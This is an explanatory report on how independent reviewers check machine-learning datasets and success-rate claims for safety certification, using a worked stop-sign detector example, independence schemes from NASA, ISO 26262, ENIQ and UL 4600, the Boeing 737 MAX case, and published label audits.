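# Independent Review of Machine-Learning Datasets and Comparison with Industry Success Rates in Safety Certification

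## Learned safety functions and what certification asks of them

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Developers now use this method for tasks on which people's safety depends, such as recognising a stop sign from a moving car, spotting an obstacle on a railway track or finding a crack in a reactor component. A function made this way is a learned function, and the developer is the organisation that builds it and applies for its certification.

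Before a learned function is used on a road or in a reactor hall, someone has to judge whether the data used to develop it was adequate and whether the developer's claims about its success rate are true. An independent review of the data can help, and a comparison with the success rates of other systems in the same industry can too, provided the rates measure the same thing.

### Data in place of a written specification

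Conventional software is a set of written rules. If a train must brake when its speed passes a limit, a programmer writes a line of code that compares the speed with the limit, and a reviewer can check that line against the requirement.

Developers cannot practically write a rule for recognising a stop sign from pixel values. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, three colour values for each pixel (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*), and the rule would have to fit a sign that is faded, tilted, half hidden by a branch or lit from behind. So the developer collects example pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is the right answer for it, usually a box that a person has drawn around the sign and a label that names it. Developers assume that some unknown function f links every possible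 image to its right answer, and training searches for a function h that comes close to f. The computer adjusts the model's internal parameters step by step to reduce a "loss", which measures how far h's answers are from the right ones. Nobody writes f down, and the finished model is a large set of numerical parameters, with no line of code that states what a stop sign looks like.

A reviewer therefore finds little to read in the program. RoboticLab's *Open issues of validating AI components* compares ordinary software with learned components, and its entry for code review is "No Code to Review". Coverage analysis, in which testers check that they have exercised every branch of a program, fails for a similar reason, because the learned part has no branches that correspond to cases in the world.

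The reviewer can examine the data. The correct functioning of a learned component "is specified by its data", according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the American advisory body for science and engineering. Training examples take the place of the written functional specification that each component has in ordinary engineering. This specification is always incomplete, since no dataset can contain every picture a camera might take. The developer has to assume that an image between two known images deserves an answer between the two known answers. This is often true, but the National Academies also describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear, which was a real pattern in its photographs but not the one its developers intended it to learn.

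The data are only part of a learned function's specification. People still write binding requirements in words, stating what the function must achieve, how often and under which conditions. Those requirements don't define which arrangements of pixels count as a stop sign, so the data have to. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) wrote in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, that the notion of specification must now include the data and the learning process as well as the code. Errors in the data are therefore errors in the specification. If the people who label the images leave out half-hidden signs, they in effect train the detector not to count them as signs.

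### Three kinds of data and two meanings of "validation"

Developers fit the function to the training data. A model can score very well on these examples by learning their peculiarities, so that score is poor evidence of how it will perform on a new road. Developers therefore keep some examples, called development test data, out of training and use them to compare candidate models and adjust settings.

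Development test data become weaker evidence each time a developer uses them to make a choice. VALU3S's *Machine Learning Model Validation*, from a European research project on checking automated systems, warns that such data introduce bias because the developer tailors the model to favour them. Suppose a developer trains fifty equally good candidate detectors and keeps the one that scores best on one set of images. That detector leads because of luck with those images, so its score will overstate its performance on new ones. The remedy is withheld test data, which the developer cannot see and which are used only to judge the finished function.

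The names vary from one publication to the next. The usage of Paterson and colleagues, a group at the University of York, maps onto the three kinds like this:

| Kind of data | What it is for | Name in Paterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fitting the function | Part of the "development data" |
| Development test data | Choosing and tuning models | The rest of the "development data", called validation data, and the "internal test data" |
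| Withheld test data | Judging the finished function | "Verification data" |

The last row is the least exact match. In the York method, the model is run on the verification data only after the development team has deemed it fit for release, and people independent of the model's development must collect and manage those data. The National Academies also want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own data. Separation is a matter of degree, since a separate team may still work for the same company.

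The word "validation" can mislead a newcomer because machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use it differently. To a machine-learning engineer, validation is part of building the model, and the validation set is the data used to tune it. To a safety engineer, validation comes near the end and checks whether the system is fit for its purpose. The National Academies distinguish this from verification, which checks whether the team built the system correctly rather than whether it built the right system. A developer can therefore report in good faith that it has "validated" a detector, meaning that it tuned the detector on a validation set, and a safety assessor can take this to mean that someone has confirmed the detector is fit for use.

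A single standard can use "validation" in both senses. ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification behind the stop-sign example below, requires developers to evaluate models on "the validation dataset" during design, and later requires a "safety validation" of the system once it is integrated into its surroundings. The word causes similar confusion in medicine. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Historical Organization and Proposal of Dataset Terminology in Deep Learning for Medicine* describes a historical review of the terms, whose authors had repeatedly been asked at a 2023 radiology meeting why doctors and engineers use the word so differently. Anyone who reads "validated" in a certification file should ask which data the developer used, and whether the developer had already used those data to make choices about the model.

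### Certification, the safety case and the operating domain

Tambon and colleagues use "certification" to mean a third party's written confirmation that a product, process or service meets its requirements. Software has been subject to certification for decades. ISO 26262 covers electronic systems in cars and DO-178C covers aircraft software, and both were developed for code that people write. In 2021, they concluded that no such certification method yet existed for machine learning.

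The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a fault in the code. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the function is still not good enough. A detector that overlooks a sign in fog usually falls under ISO 21448, since the camera, processor and program may all be working as built. ISO says that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It asks instead for an assurance argument specific to each project.

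An argument of this kind, together with its evidence, is a safety case. Paterson and colleagues describe it as a set of evidence with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. For a learned detector, the top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in its defined environment. Narrower claims support it: that the engineers translated the safety requirements properly into targets for the model, that the data were sufficient, that the training process was appropriate, and that the model passed tests that were independent of development. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, labelling checks or a log of design decisions. The case also lists its assumptions. In the York method, one assumption is that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle identified the right requirements, and good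 data cannot correct a mistake in those requirements.

The "defined environment" is the operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the definition used at the United Nations, which is the conditions under which an automated driving feature "is designed to operate". The National Academies give the example of a system for freeways in daytime and good weather. The operating domain determines what the data have to cover, and a success rate from one domain is no evidence about another. New kinds of vehicle and new objects still appear inside the domain, so defining it does not make the world predictable.

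In certification, the developer builds the function and assembles the evidence. An independent reviewer who took no part in producing that evidence judges it. The certifying authority makes the formal decision and may rely on the reviewer's findings or do its own review.

For automated vehicles, the authority's role depends on the country. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an industry vendor's account, describes two legal routes. Under the first, countries write a global technical regulation into their own law and apply it through national type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, or through self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the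 vehicle complies. The second is UN Regulation No. 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's type approvals. This regulation was still pending in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and opens a six-month period for objections. Self-certification hardly counts as certification under Tambon and colleagues' definition, because no third party gives assurance.

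Both sets of rules rely on the safety case. According to the record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 session of the forum that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach depends heavily on judgement, because finding the weak points in a safety argument takes more competence than reading a test result.

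### The stop-sign detector

In January 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, published a worked example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, written by Richard Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) examines a learned function that detects road signs for a self-driving vehicle, concentrating on stop signs. Paterson and colleagues, including Hawkins, discuss essentially the same example in a journal article.

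The detector is one part of a processing chain that begins with raw images from a video camera. A pre-processing stage evens out the light, removes noise and resizes each image. It may also reject images that are too dark or damaged to use, in which case the vehicle can fall back to a safe state. The detector then draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object. An object database combines these detections with information from other channels and tracks each object's position and direction. A decision component uses the database to choose an action, which the brakes, accelerator and steering carry out. A detector error can create a hazard by causing the database to omit a real sign, include one that does not exist, or record a real sign in the wrong place.

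The safety requirements come from the vehicle and work inwards. Engineers first settle how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving are tolerable. They divide by the number of signs the vehicle will meet in that distance, which gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera shows each sign many times as the vehicle approaches, so they next work out how many frames with a detection the decision component needs before it can respond safely. The vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away detection has to begin. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

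- The detector must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where none exists. Paterson and colleagues set the limit at a probability of less than 1% in each frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A car travelling at a steady 50 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds. If its camera took 20 frames a second, the sign would appear in about 115 frames, and a detector that just met the first figure in the requirement would miss it in about six of them.

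False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or prompt another driver to overtake suddenly. Hawkins words this requirement awkwardly: the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, or only that they must not occur in more than 99%, which would be no protection at all. The journal version removes the ambiguity. However, at 20 frames a second, a detector just inside the 1% limit could still report a phantom sign about once every five seconds, so the limit is tolerable only if the decision component requires evidence from more than one frame.

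The position requirement exists because a sign's location shows which traffic it applies to. If a car on the main carriageway of a motorway assigns an exit-road sign to its own lane, it might brake hard.

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a target for a composite score (mean average precision) and requirements on the data. The data consisted of about 52,000 images from roads in Germany, covering 43 classes of sign. A fifth of each class went into the internal test data. People outside the development work created the verification data.

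The detector is an illustrative example that nobody has certified and that is not on sale. Hawkins describes one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, omits some of the standard's requirements, and gives no figure for the tolerable number of missed signs on which the 95% is supposed to be based. The example is useful because its steps are visible, but it would be a mistake to cite 95% within 80 metres as an accepted industry benchmark.

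Suppose a developer brings a road-sign detector to an authority and claims that it succeeds in 96% of frames. The developer chose the data that stand in for part of the specification, and may also have chosen the data used to measure the 96%. Should an outsider examine both the data and the claimed performance before anyone relies on them? The authority will also want to know whether 96% is good. The UN rules already call for driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, and Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers might use the same standard to set the tolerable number of missed signs. Rival developers will also have figures, but from other roads, cameras and ways of counting. How can anyone compare the detector's success rate with theirs fairly?

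## Who counts as an independent reviewer

The developer of the road-sign detector could ask a colleague in another department, a testing company or a government laboratory to check the detector's data and its 96% figure. None of these reviewers helped to produce the evidence, so all of them meet the minimum condition for independence. But the colleague's boss may want the detector on sale by spring, the testing company hopes for more work from the same client, and the laboratory may see only the images the developer chose to send.

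### Four kinds of independence

NASA requires an independent check of the software on its largest and riskiest projects, including human spaceflight. *SWE-141*, the handbook entry for this rule, divides independence into three kinds. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) find the same division in the engineering standard IEEE 1012.

- Independence from the development team means that the reviewer had no hand in building the product. NASA calls this technical independence.
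- Independence from the developer's management means that the reviewer reports to someone else and decides what to examine, how and when.
- Independence from the developer's money means that the developer does not control the reviewer's budget.

For a learned function, it makes sense to add independence from the developer's data and tools, which means the reviewer uses test images, labels and scoring software from other sources. A reviewer who works only with the developer's data accepts the developer's judgment about, for example, what counts as a stop sign.

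A reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. Suppose a university laboratory with no ties to the developer checks the detector for free. The developer sends 5,000 labelled images and a scoring program, and the laboratory runs the detector and gets 96%. The laboratory is independent of the developer's team, management and money, but it has confirmed little more than that the score was calculated correctly. If the labellers left half-hidden signs unmarked, the laboratory's score won't count the detector's failures to spot them either. An engineer in the developer's own safety department might instead drive around for a month with a new camera and have an outside firm label the pictures. That engineer would have independent data but would still be paid by the developer.

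Under NASA's rules, reviewers can also be outside the development team but paid by the project they are judging. When a project meets the criteria for an independent check but the agency's central programme can't afford it, the project must pay for the check itself or obtain a waiver.

### How existing schemes grade independence

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in cars' electronic systems, grades reviewers from I0 to I3. The required grade depends on how dangerous a failure would be. In the 2018 edition, the functional safety assessment needs an I3 reviewer for the most demanding class of function and an I2 reviewer for the next class down. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same four labels with different meanings.

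| Grade | ISO 26262 | *R-BED* |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | A review is advisable but optional; anyone but the author may do it | The team that builds or operates the system assesses itself |
| I1 | A review is compulsory; anyone but the author may do it | A separate team in the same reporting line |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | A separate function in the organisation, with its own reporting line |
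| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority over release | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

Under ISO 26262, an "I3 review" may be done by an employee of the developer, but under *R-BED* it requires an outsider with no commercial stake in the result. That condition is hard to meet. A testing company that the client can replace next year arguably has such a stake, even if its fee is fixed.

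The nuclear industry has a longer-standing arrangement. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidelines for showing that a non-destructive test, such as an ultrasonic scan for cracks, can find the defects it is meant to find. A "qualification body" plans the examination, assesses the written evidence, supervises any trials on test pieces and issues the certificate. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) describes three types:

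- Type 1 is an independent third-party organisation.
- Type 2 is an independent part of the plant operator's own organisation, set up permanently or for the long term.
- Type 3 is a body formed for one particular qualification.

These types don't form a single scale, because Types 1 and 2 differ in whom the reviewers work for, while Type 3 is defined by how long the body lasts. A reader can therefore infer little about a body's ties to the operator from knowing that it was Type 3.

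ENIQ doesn't assign a type to each level of danger either. Under ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025), the company licensed to run the plant sets a qualification level, sometimes in agreement with the regulator. The level depends mainly on how important the component is for safety and how much the plant relies on the inspection to confirm that the component is sound. Three levels are usual, and the higher ones generally require the members of the qualification body to be more independent. A seam weld around a reactor pressure vessel would probably get the highest level. At the other extreme, a short statement based on existing evidence may be enough.

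The operator has considerable control over the qualification of its inspections. It decides which inspections need qualification, receives the qualification plan for acceptance and, unless regulations require qualification, decides whether the qualification body must be separate from it. ENIQ sets some limits on this control. An in-house body that has to be independent should have a quality system that protects it from commercial and operational considerations. In blind trials, the body also keeps the details of the defects from the inspectors. When it finds a weakness in an inspection procedure, it reports the problem but leaves the operator responsible for revising the procedure, so that it doesn't judge its own revisions. Where the law requires qualification, the certificate is only supporting evidence, and the regulator still has to approve the inspection.

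UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in April 2020, also allows an in-house reviewer. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that a developer audits itself and also obtains an independent assessment, whose result it need not announce. The assessor may be an employee, although Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encouraged developers to use an outside firm. NASA would reject an in-house assessor because it bars any reviewer that belongs to a company associated with the developer.

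The assessor's job changed between the first and second editions of ANSI/UL 4600. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judged its technical content. An assessor could thus confirm that a claim about braking distance cited a test report without checking whether the report was sound. Under the second edition, of March 2022, an independent organisation examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case, according to the blog post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*. That organisation may still be part of the same company, at arm's length. A third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, followed in 2023.

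TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, offers outside review. It has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents an early version, in which an independent third party confirms that an application meets the requirements. The paper defines four criticality levels, based on how an application's decisions affect people, organisations and the environment. It limits certification to low-risk applications of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), which excludes a stop-sign detector because it is not low-risk.

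*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the extended catalogue, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. To judge performance, the auditors need a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on "independent samples" from that setting. Here "independent" means that each sample is drawn without regard to the others. It has nothing to do with who employs the auditor. A hundred consecutive video frames of one stop sign are not independent samples, even if an independent laboratory filmed them.

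European law often doesn't require an outside reviewer. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, employment and biometric identification. The second is systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products. Article 43 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets developers of most listed systems assess their own systems. Biometric systems, however, need assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a national authority, unless the developer has applied the relevant European standards in full. A learned function in a medical device follows the procedure for the device, which often involves a notified body. Vehicles, aircraft and trains stay largely under their own approval laws, so the AI Act alone would not require a notified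 body to assess the road-sign detector.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The argument for an outsider

The case for bringing in an outsider depends on three claims:

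1. The developer gains if the function passes.
2. The developer's own people tend to overlook the developer's mistakes, because they share the assumptions behind them.
3. An outsider gains less from a pass and shares fewer of those assumptions.

The developer gains from a pass, and even without fraud, that interest can affect small, defensible choices. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 50 of 1,000 test frames, a success rate of 95%. Someone looks through the misses, decides that 15 are too blurred to be fair, and removes them. The detector now misses 35 of 985 frames, and its success rate is 96.4%. Each removal may be reasonable, but nobody checked the successes for blurred frames.

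The usual reply is that outside reviewers have interests too. The developer generally pays them, and a lenient reviewer is more likely to be hired again. Certification companies also benefit when people believe certification is necessary. Panel Builder US quotes Jennifer Scanlon, the chief executive of UL Solutions, calling independent safety certification "essential to public trust" in an article about certificates that UL Solutions had just awarded. She may well be right, but her company has an interest in people believing it. This is a good objection to letting developers choose and pay their own reviewers, but it has less force against NASA's arrangement, in which a separate budget pays for the review and one NASA facility does the work unless the agency approves an alternative. A project therefore can't easily switch to a more lenient reviewer. An authority that certifies road vehicles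 could do something similar by collecting the fee from the developer and assigning the reviewer itself.

Some evidence suggests that developers overlook their own mistakes. NASA reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives uncover new problems. This account comes from a programme that exists to provide independent checks, so it is weak evidence on its own.

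Sion and April tested the idea in a controlled experiment with AI coding agents in place of people. An agent wrote three small software services from written specifications, along with tests for its own code. On average, those tests caught 85.1% of 46 faults that the researchers planted. Tests by a fresh copy of the same model, which wrote its first tests from the specification before seeing the code, caught 95.4%. The original agent's code was correct in every run, but its tests missed faults because they didn't check some subtle interactions that the code handled properly. The fresh copy also pointed out two of five ambiguities that the researchers had deliberately left in one specification, and the original agent pointed out neither of them. A reviewer of the road-sign data might similarly ask whether a sign painted on the back of a lorry counts, a question the labelling team may have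 settled months earlier without writing down the answer.

The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the difference came from the other 12. The experiment also used faults planted in ordinary software, so it provides no direct evidence about errors in training data.

Sion and April also tested a verifier built on another company's model. It caught 85.1% of the faults, no better than the original agent's own tests, which suggests that using a different organisation is not enough. They compared only one pair of models, so they can't tell whether the second model was less capable at this task. They also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently developed programs still tended to fail together. Similarly, two companies that learned to build road-sign datasets from the same public examples could easily omit the same rare sign. Sion and April's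 experiment supports starting afresh from the requirements, which a developer could arrange in-house, more clearly than it supports hiring another company.

Outsiders also know the system less well. The developer's engineers know which camera gave trouble last winter and which labelling firm they stopped using, and a reviewer may not find this in any file. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Sion and April's experiment, a defect in the researchers' test program made 282 of the verifiers' tests fail on every program, correct or not. The defect was discovered when one of the agents under review objected that the tests were at fault. Developers should therefore be able to respond to a reviewer's findings, but not to decide whether the response is good enough. ENIQ includes this kind of exchange in its open trials, where the inspection team knows about the defects and must fully explain and justify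 its results to the qualification body.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of an in-house arrangement comes from aviation. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

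The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from several countries' aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, 39% of respondents in this role had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

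The people who understood MCAS worked under pressure from their employer, Boeing. Moving the whole review to the FAA would have dealt with that pressure, but would not have helped much unless Boeing had also explained clearly what MCAS could do, because people outside the company lacked that knowledge.

This applies only partly to learned functions. Engineers wrote MCAS as rules, and it did roughly what they had designed it to do. The problems were in the design and in assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. A learned function has more places where an assumption like this can go unnoticed, such as the instructions to labellers or the choice of roads to film, so an uninformed authority is probably more dangerous. But an authority can make up for some of its ignorance by testing a detector on its own images. One aircraft also can't show how often delegation fails. The FAA had delegated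 work to manufacturers for decades, on many aircraft that proved safe.

### Cost, delay and scarce reviewers

An outside review takes time. TÜV AUSTRIA says its own procedure, which includes document reviews, interviews and technical inspections, takes three to four months from commissioning to certificate. A developer that retrains its detector every month could not go through this for each version. Mistaken objections also cause delay. Sion and April calculated that if every failed test had blocked a release, the most thorough verifier would have held up a correct program in 8 of 15 cases, even after they corrected their own test program.

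Few people understand both machine learning and safety engineering, and the money to pay them is also scarce. Even NASA can't fund an independent check for every project that meets its criteria. In a 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's software, the National Academies warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks. They recommended that the checks instead cover more when an undiscovered error would be costly, changes are large and deadlines are critical.

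NASA and ENIQ both reserve the most demanding review for the projects or components where failure would do the most harm, and ENIQ argues that this lets operators extend some form of qualification to many more components. A detector that helps decide whether a car stops belongs near the top of any such ranking. If the authority can afford only part of an ideal review, it should probably spend the money on fresh test data and on a reviewer whom the developer cannot dismiss. A review by an outside company is worth less if the developer chose the company, paid it and supplied all the images.

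## What a dataset review checks

A reviewer of the road-sign detector has to decide whether its images and labels are good enough for the roads where the vehicle will drive. The review covers seven things, in this order: the origin of the data and the rights to them, their match to the operating domain, label accuracy, class balance, completeness, the separation of training and test data, and change control. For each, the reviewer needs material from the developer, a test to run on it, and a definition of failure that both sides accept before they see the result.

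In the stop-sign example, Hawkins sets five requirements for the data and justifies each in a few sentences:

| | Requirement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The images represent what the vehicle's own camera will record | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| 2 | Every road sign in the images is one found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team searched for irrelevant signs and removed them |
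| 3 | Every box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The labellers had training, and the team checked random samples of boxes |
| 4 | Each sign in the UK's 2016 traffic-sign regulations has an equal number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| 5 | The samples cover every viable combination of the listed weather, lighting, obscuration and damage levels | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |

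Most of the justifications address something slightly different from the requirement beside them, and a sceptical reviewer should notice that.

### Origin and rights

The reviewer asks where, when and with which camera each batch of images was recorded, who labelled it, and under what licence the developer holds it. To test the answers, the reviewer picks perhaps 50 images at random and has the developer trace each one back to its recording and licence. An image fails if the developer can't trace it, because nobody can then tell which part of the operating domain it represents. An image also fails if its licence doesn't allow the use, because the developer might later have to delete such images and would then lose the evidence for the certificate.

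Old collections need particular care. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to compare document-sorting programs. The documents became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and nobody had curated them for machine learning. The audit found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Road images also contain personal data, such as faces and number plates, which a developer may have to blur or replace. Blurring or replacing them could change what a model learns, so the reviewer should ask for results before and after. Larson and Leach replaced the personal details in their documents with invented ones and found that one classifier's predictions on 445 résumés did not change.

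Hawkins describes a team that built its detector from a network already used in a self-driving truck, keeping the learned parameters because this made training faster and cheaper. The images used to train the truck's network therefore helped shape the detector, and a review of only the 52,000 sign images would miss them. The reviewer should ask what those earlier images were and whether any of them reappear in the test data.

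### Match to the operating domain

Hawkins notes that Requirement 1 covers both the type of camera and its position on the vehicle, but the justification mentions only performance and resolution. Two cameras with the same resolution can still differ in colour, exposure and lens blur, and a camera mounted lower sees signs from a different angle. A reviewer should treat the cameras' similarity as an assumption until someone tests it. The developer could mount both cameras on one car, drive a set of UK routes and run the detector on both recordings. If the detector's success rate is lower on the new camera's recording by more than a limit set beforehand, the old images do not represent the new camera well enough.

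The justification for requirement 2 satisfies little more than the requirement's wording, which is that every sign in the images must be a UK sign. Removing the German signs achieves that, but it cannot add missing UK signs, which the requirement does not cover. British traffic also keeps left, so most signs stand on the other side of the picture, and British speed limits are in miles per hour. Stop signs look much alike in the two countries, so the German images are a reasonable start for that one class. The reviewer should accept that the team removed the irrelevant signs, but not that this makes the data representative of UK roads, because only recordings from UK roads can show that.

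Larson and Leach found that models trained on images of the tobacco documents lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from elsewhere. Part of the drop came from a shortcut the models had learned, which was to use the lawyers' identification codes that appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of those codes sorted 69% of the documents correctly, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the 16 categories. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. These figures don't show how much accuracy a sign detector would lose between Germany and Britain, but the reviewer can look for the same kind of shortcut by painting over the sign in each image and running the detector again. If it still detects a stop sign, it has learned to use something in the surroundings.

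### Label accuracy

To check labels, the reviewer asks for the labellers' instructions, a record of their disagreements, and the results of the developer's own checks. The reviewer also relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. The reviewer and the developer should agree in advance on the highest acceptable error rate.

Hawkins's team trained its labellers to mark partly hidden signs and checked random samples of the boxes they drew. Both steps are sensible, but Hawkins does not report the sample size or the error rate at which the team would have rejected the labels. Checking boxes also cannot reveal signs the labellers missed. To find those, the reviewer has to sample whole images and search each one.

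A reviewer who checks 300 randomly drawn labels and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. A higher error rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. For n labels without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. In a set of 52,000 labels, an error rate of 1% would still mean 520 wrong labels.

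The result is much weaker evidence about any one kind of sign. If the 43 classes are equally common, a sample of 300 contains about seven stop signs. Seven correct labels rule out only error rates above about 35% for that class. Suppose a fifth of the stop-sign labels are wrong and all the others are right. About one sample in four would contain no errors, and the reviewer would pass the dataset despite a serious fault in its most important class.

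Stratified sampling deals with this by drawing a separate sample from each class. Drawing 300 labels from each of the 43 classes would mean checking 12,900, about a quarter of the dataset. The reviewer can check fewer labels, 2,778, by drawing 300 stop signs and 59 signs from each of the other 42 classes. If the reviewer finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% for stop signs and below about 5% for each other class, with 95% confidence in each case. The reviewer can divide the stop signs further and draw extra samples of half-hidden or rain-blurred ones. To estimate the error rate of the whole dataset from such a sample, the reviewer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset.

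This calculation accounts for random variation in sampling but assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker notices only 80% of them, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

### What label audits have found

Larson and Leach's audit shows how much work a complete check takes. RVL-CDIP's creators had published no definitions of its 16 categories, so the researchers first had to write some. Seven volunteer students then spent about two years marking the labels of all 400,000 documents as right, wrong or unsure. The project lead reviewed every label marked wrong or unsure and a sample of those marked right. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

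In an earlier study, the same group sampled 1,000 training documents from each category and estimated an error rate of 9.8%, counting documents with more than one valid label. The full check gave 10.45% for the same part of the collection, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who see a whole category notice more borderline cases, though they conclude only that a sample can understate the error rate. Their own figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the annotators' agreement on a test of 1,500 documents was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

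The best published accuracy on this dataset is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the incorrect labels.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited a medical test set, MedCalc-Bench, with much less human labour. Each item has a patient's notes and asks for a medical score, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. The benchmark's creators had extracted the facts with the language model GPT-4 and calculated the answers with scripts. Ye and colleagues ran another language model five times on each of the 1,047 test items and flagged the 279 (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the script counted part of a coma score twice.

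They then had the second model recalculate the answers without seeing the originals. It gave consistent answers for 887 items. Of those, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model judged another 66 impossible to answer from the notes, together 27.3% of the test set. Physicians then worked through 50 of the items on which the old and new answers disagreed most. They agreed with the new answer on 37 items and the old one on 10. Those figures do not describe the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the items for their disagreement. Only one physician looked at each item, and the 27% estimate still rests mainly on the model's judgment.

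Neither dataset supports a certified safety function, and their error rates can't be used to estimate those of a road-sign dataset. Recognising a stop sign, which has a standard shape, is easier than telling a letter from a memo. Signs that are half hidden, twisted or painted on the back of a lorry are harder to classify, and labellers may depend on the instructions for these as much as Larson and Leach's students did.

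Developers also have reason to want such an audit, because wrong labels can make a good function score poorly. Ye and colleagues found that four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

### Why software misses consistent errors

Software can find wrong labels at lower cost than human reviewers when errors are rare and scattered. In a method called confident learning, engineers train a model on the labels and look for examples where it confidently predicts a different label. The method relies on the model learning mainly from correct labels. In RVL-CDIP, the errors were common and consistent. So many memos were labeled "letter" that a model trained on them learned the mistake and became confident in it. Larson and Leach concluded that only human review could establish the dataset's error rate.

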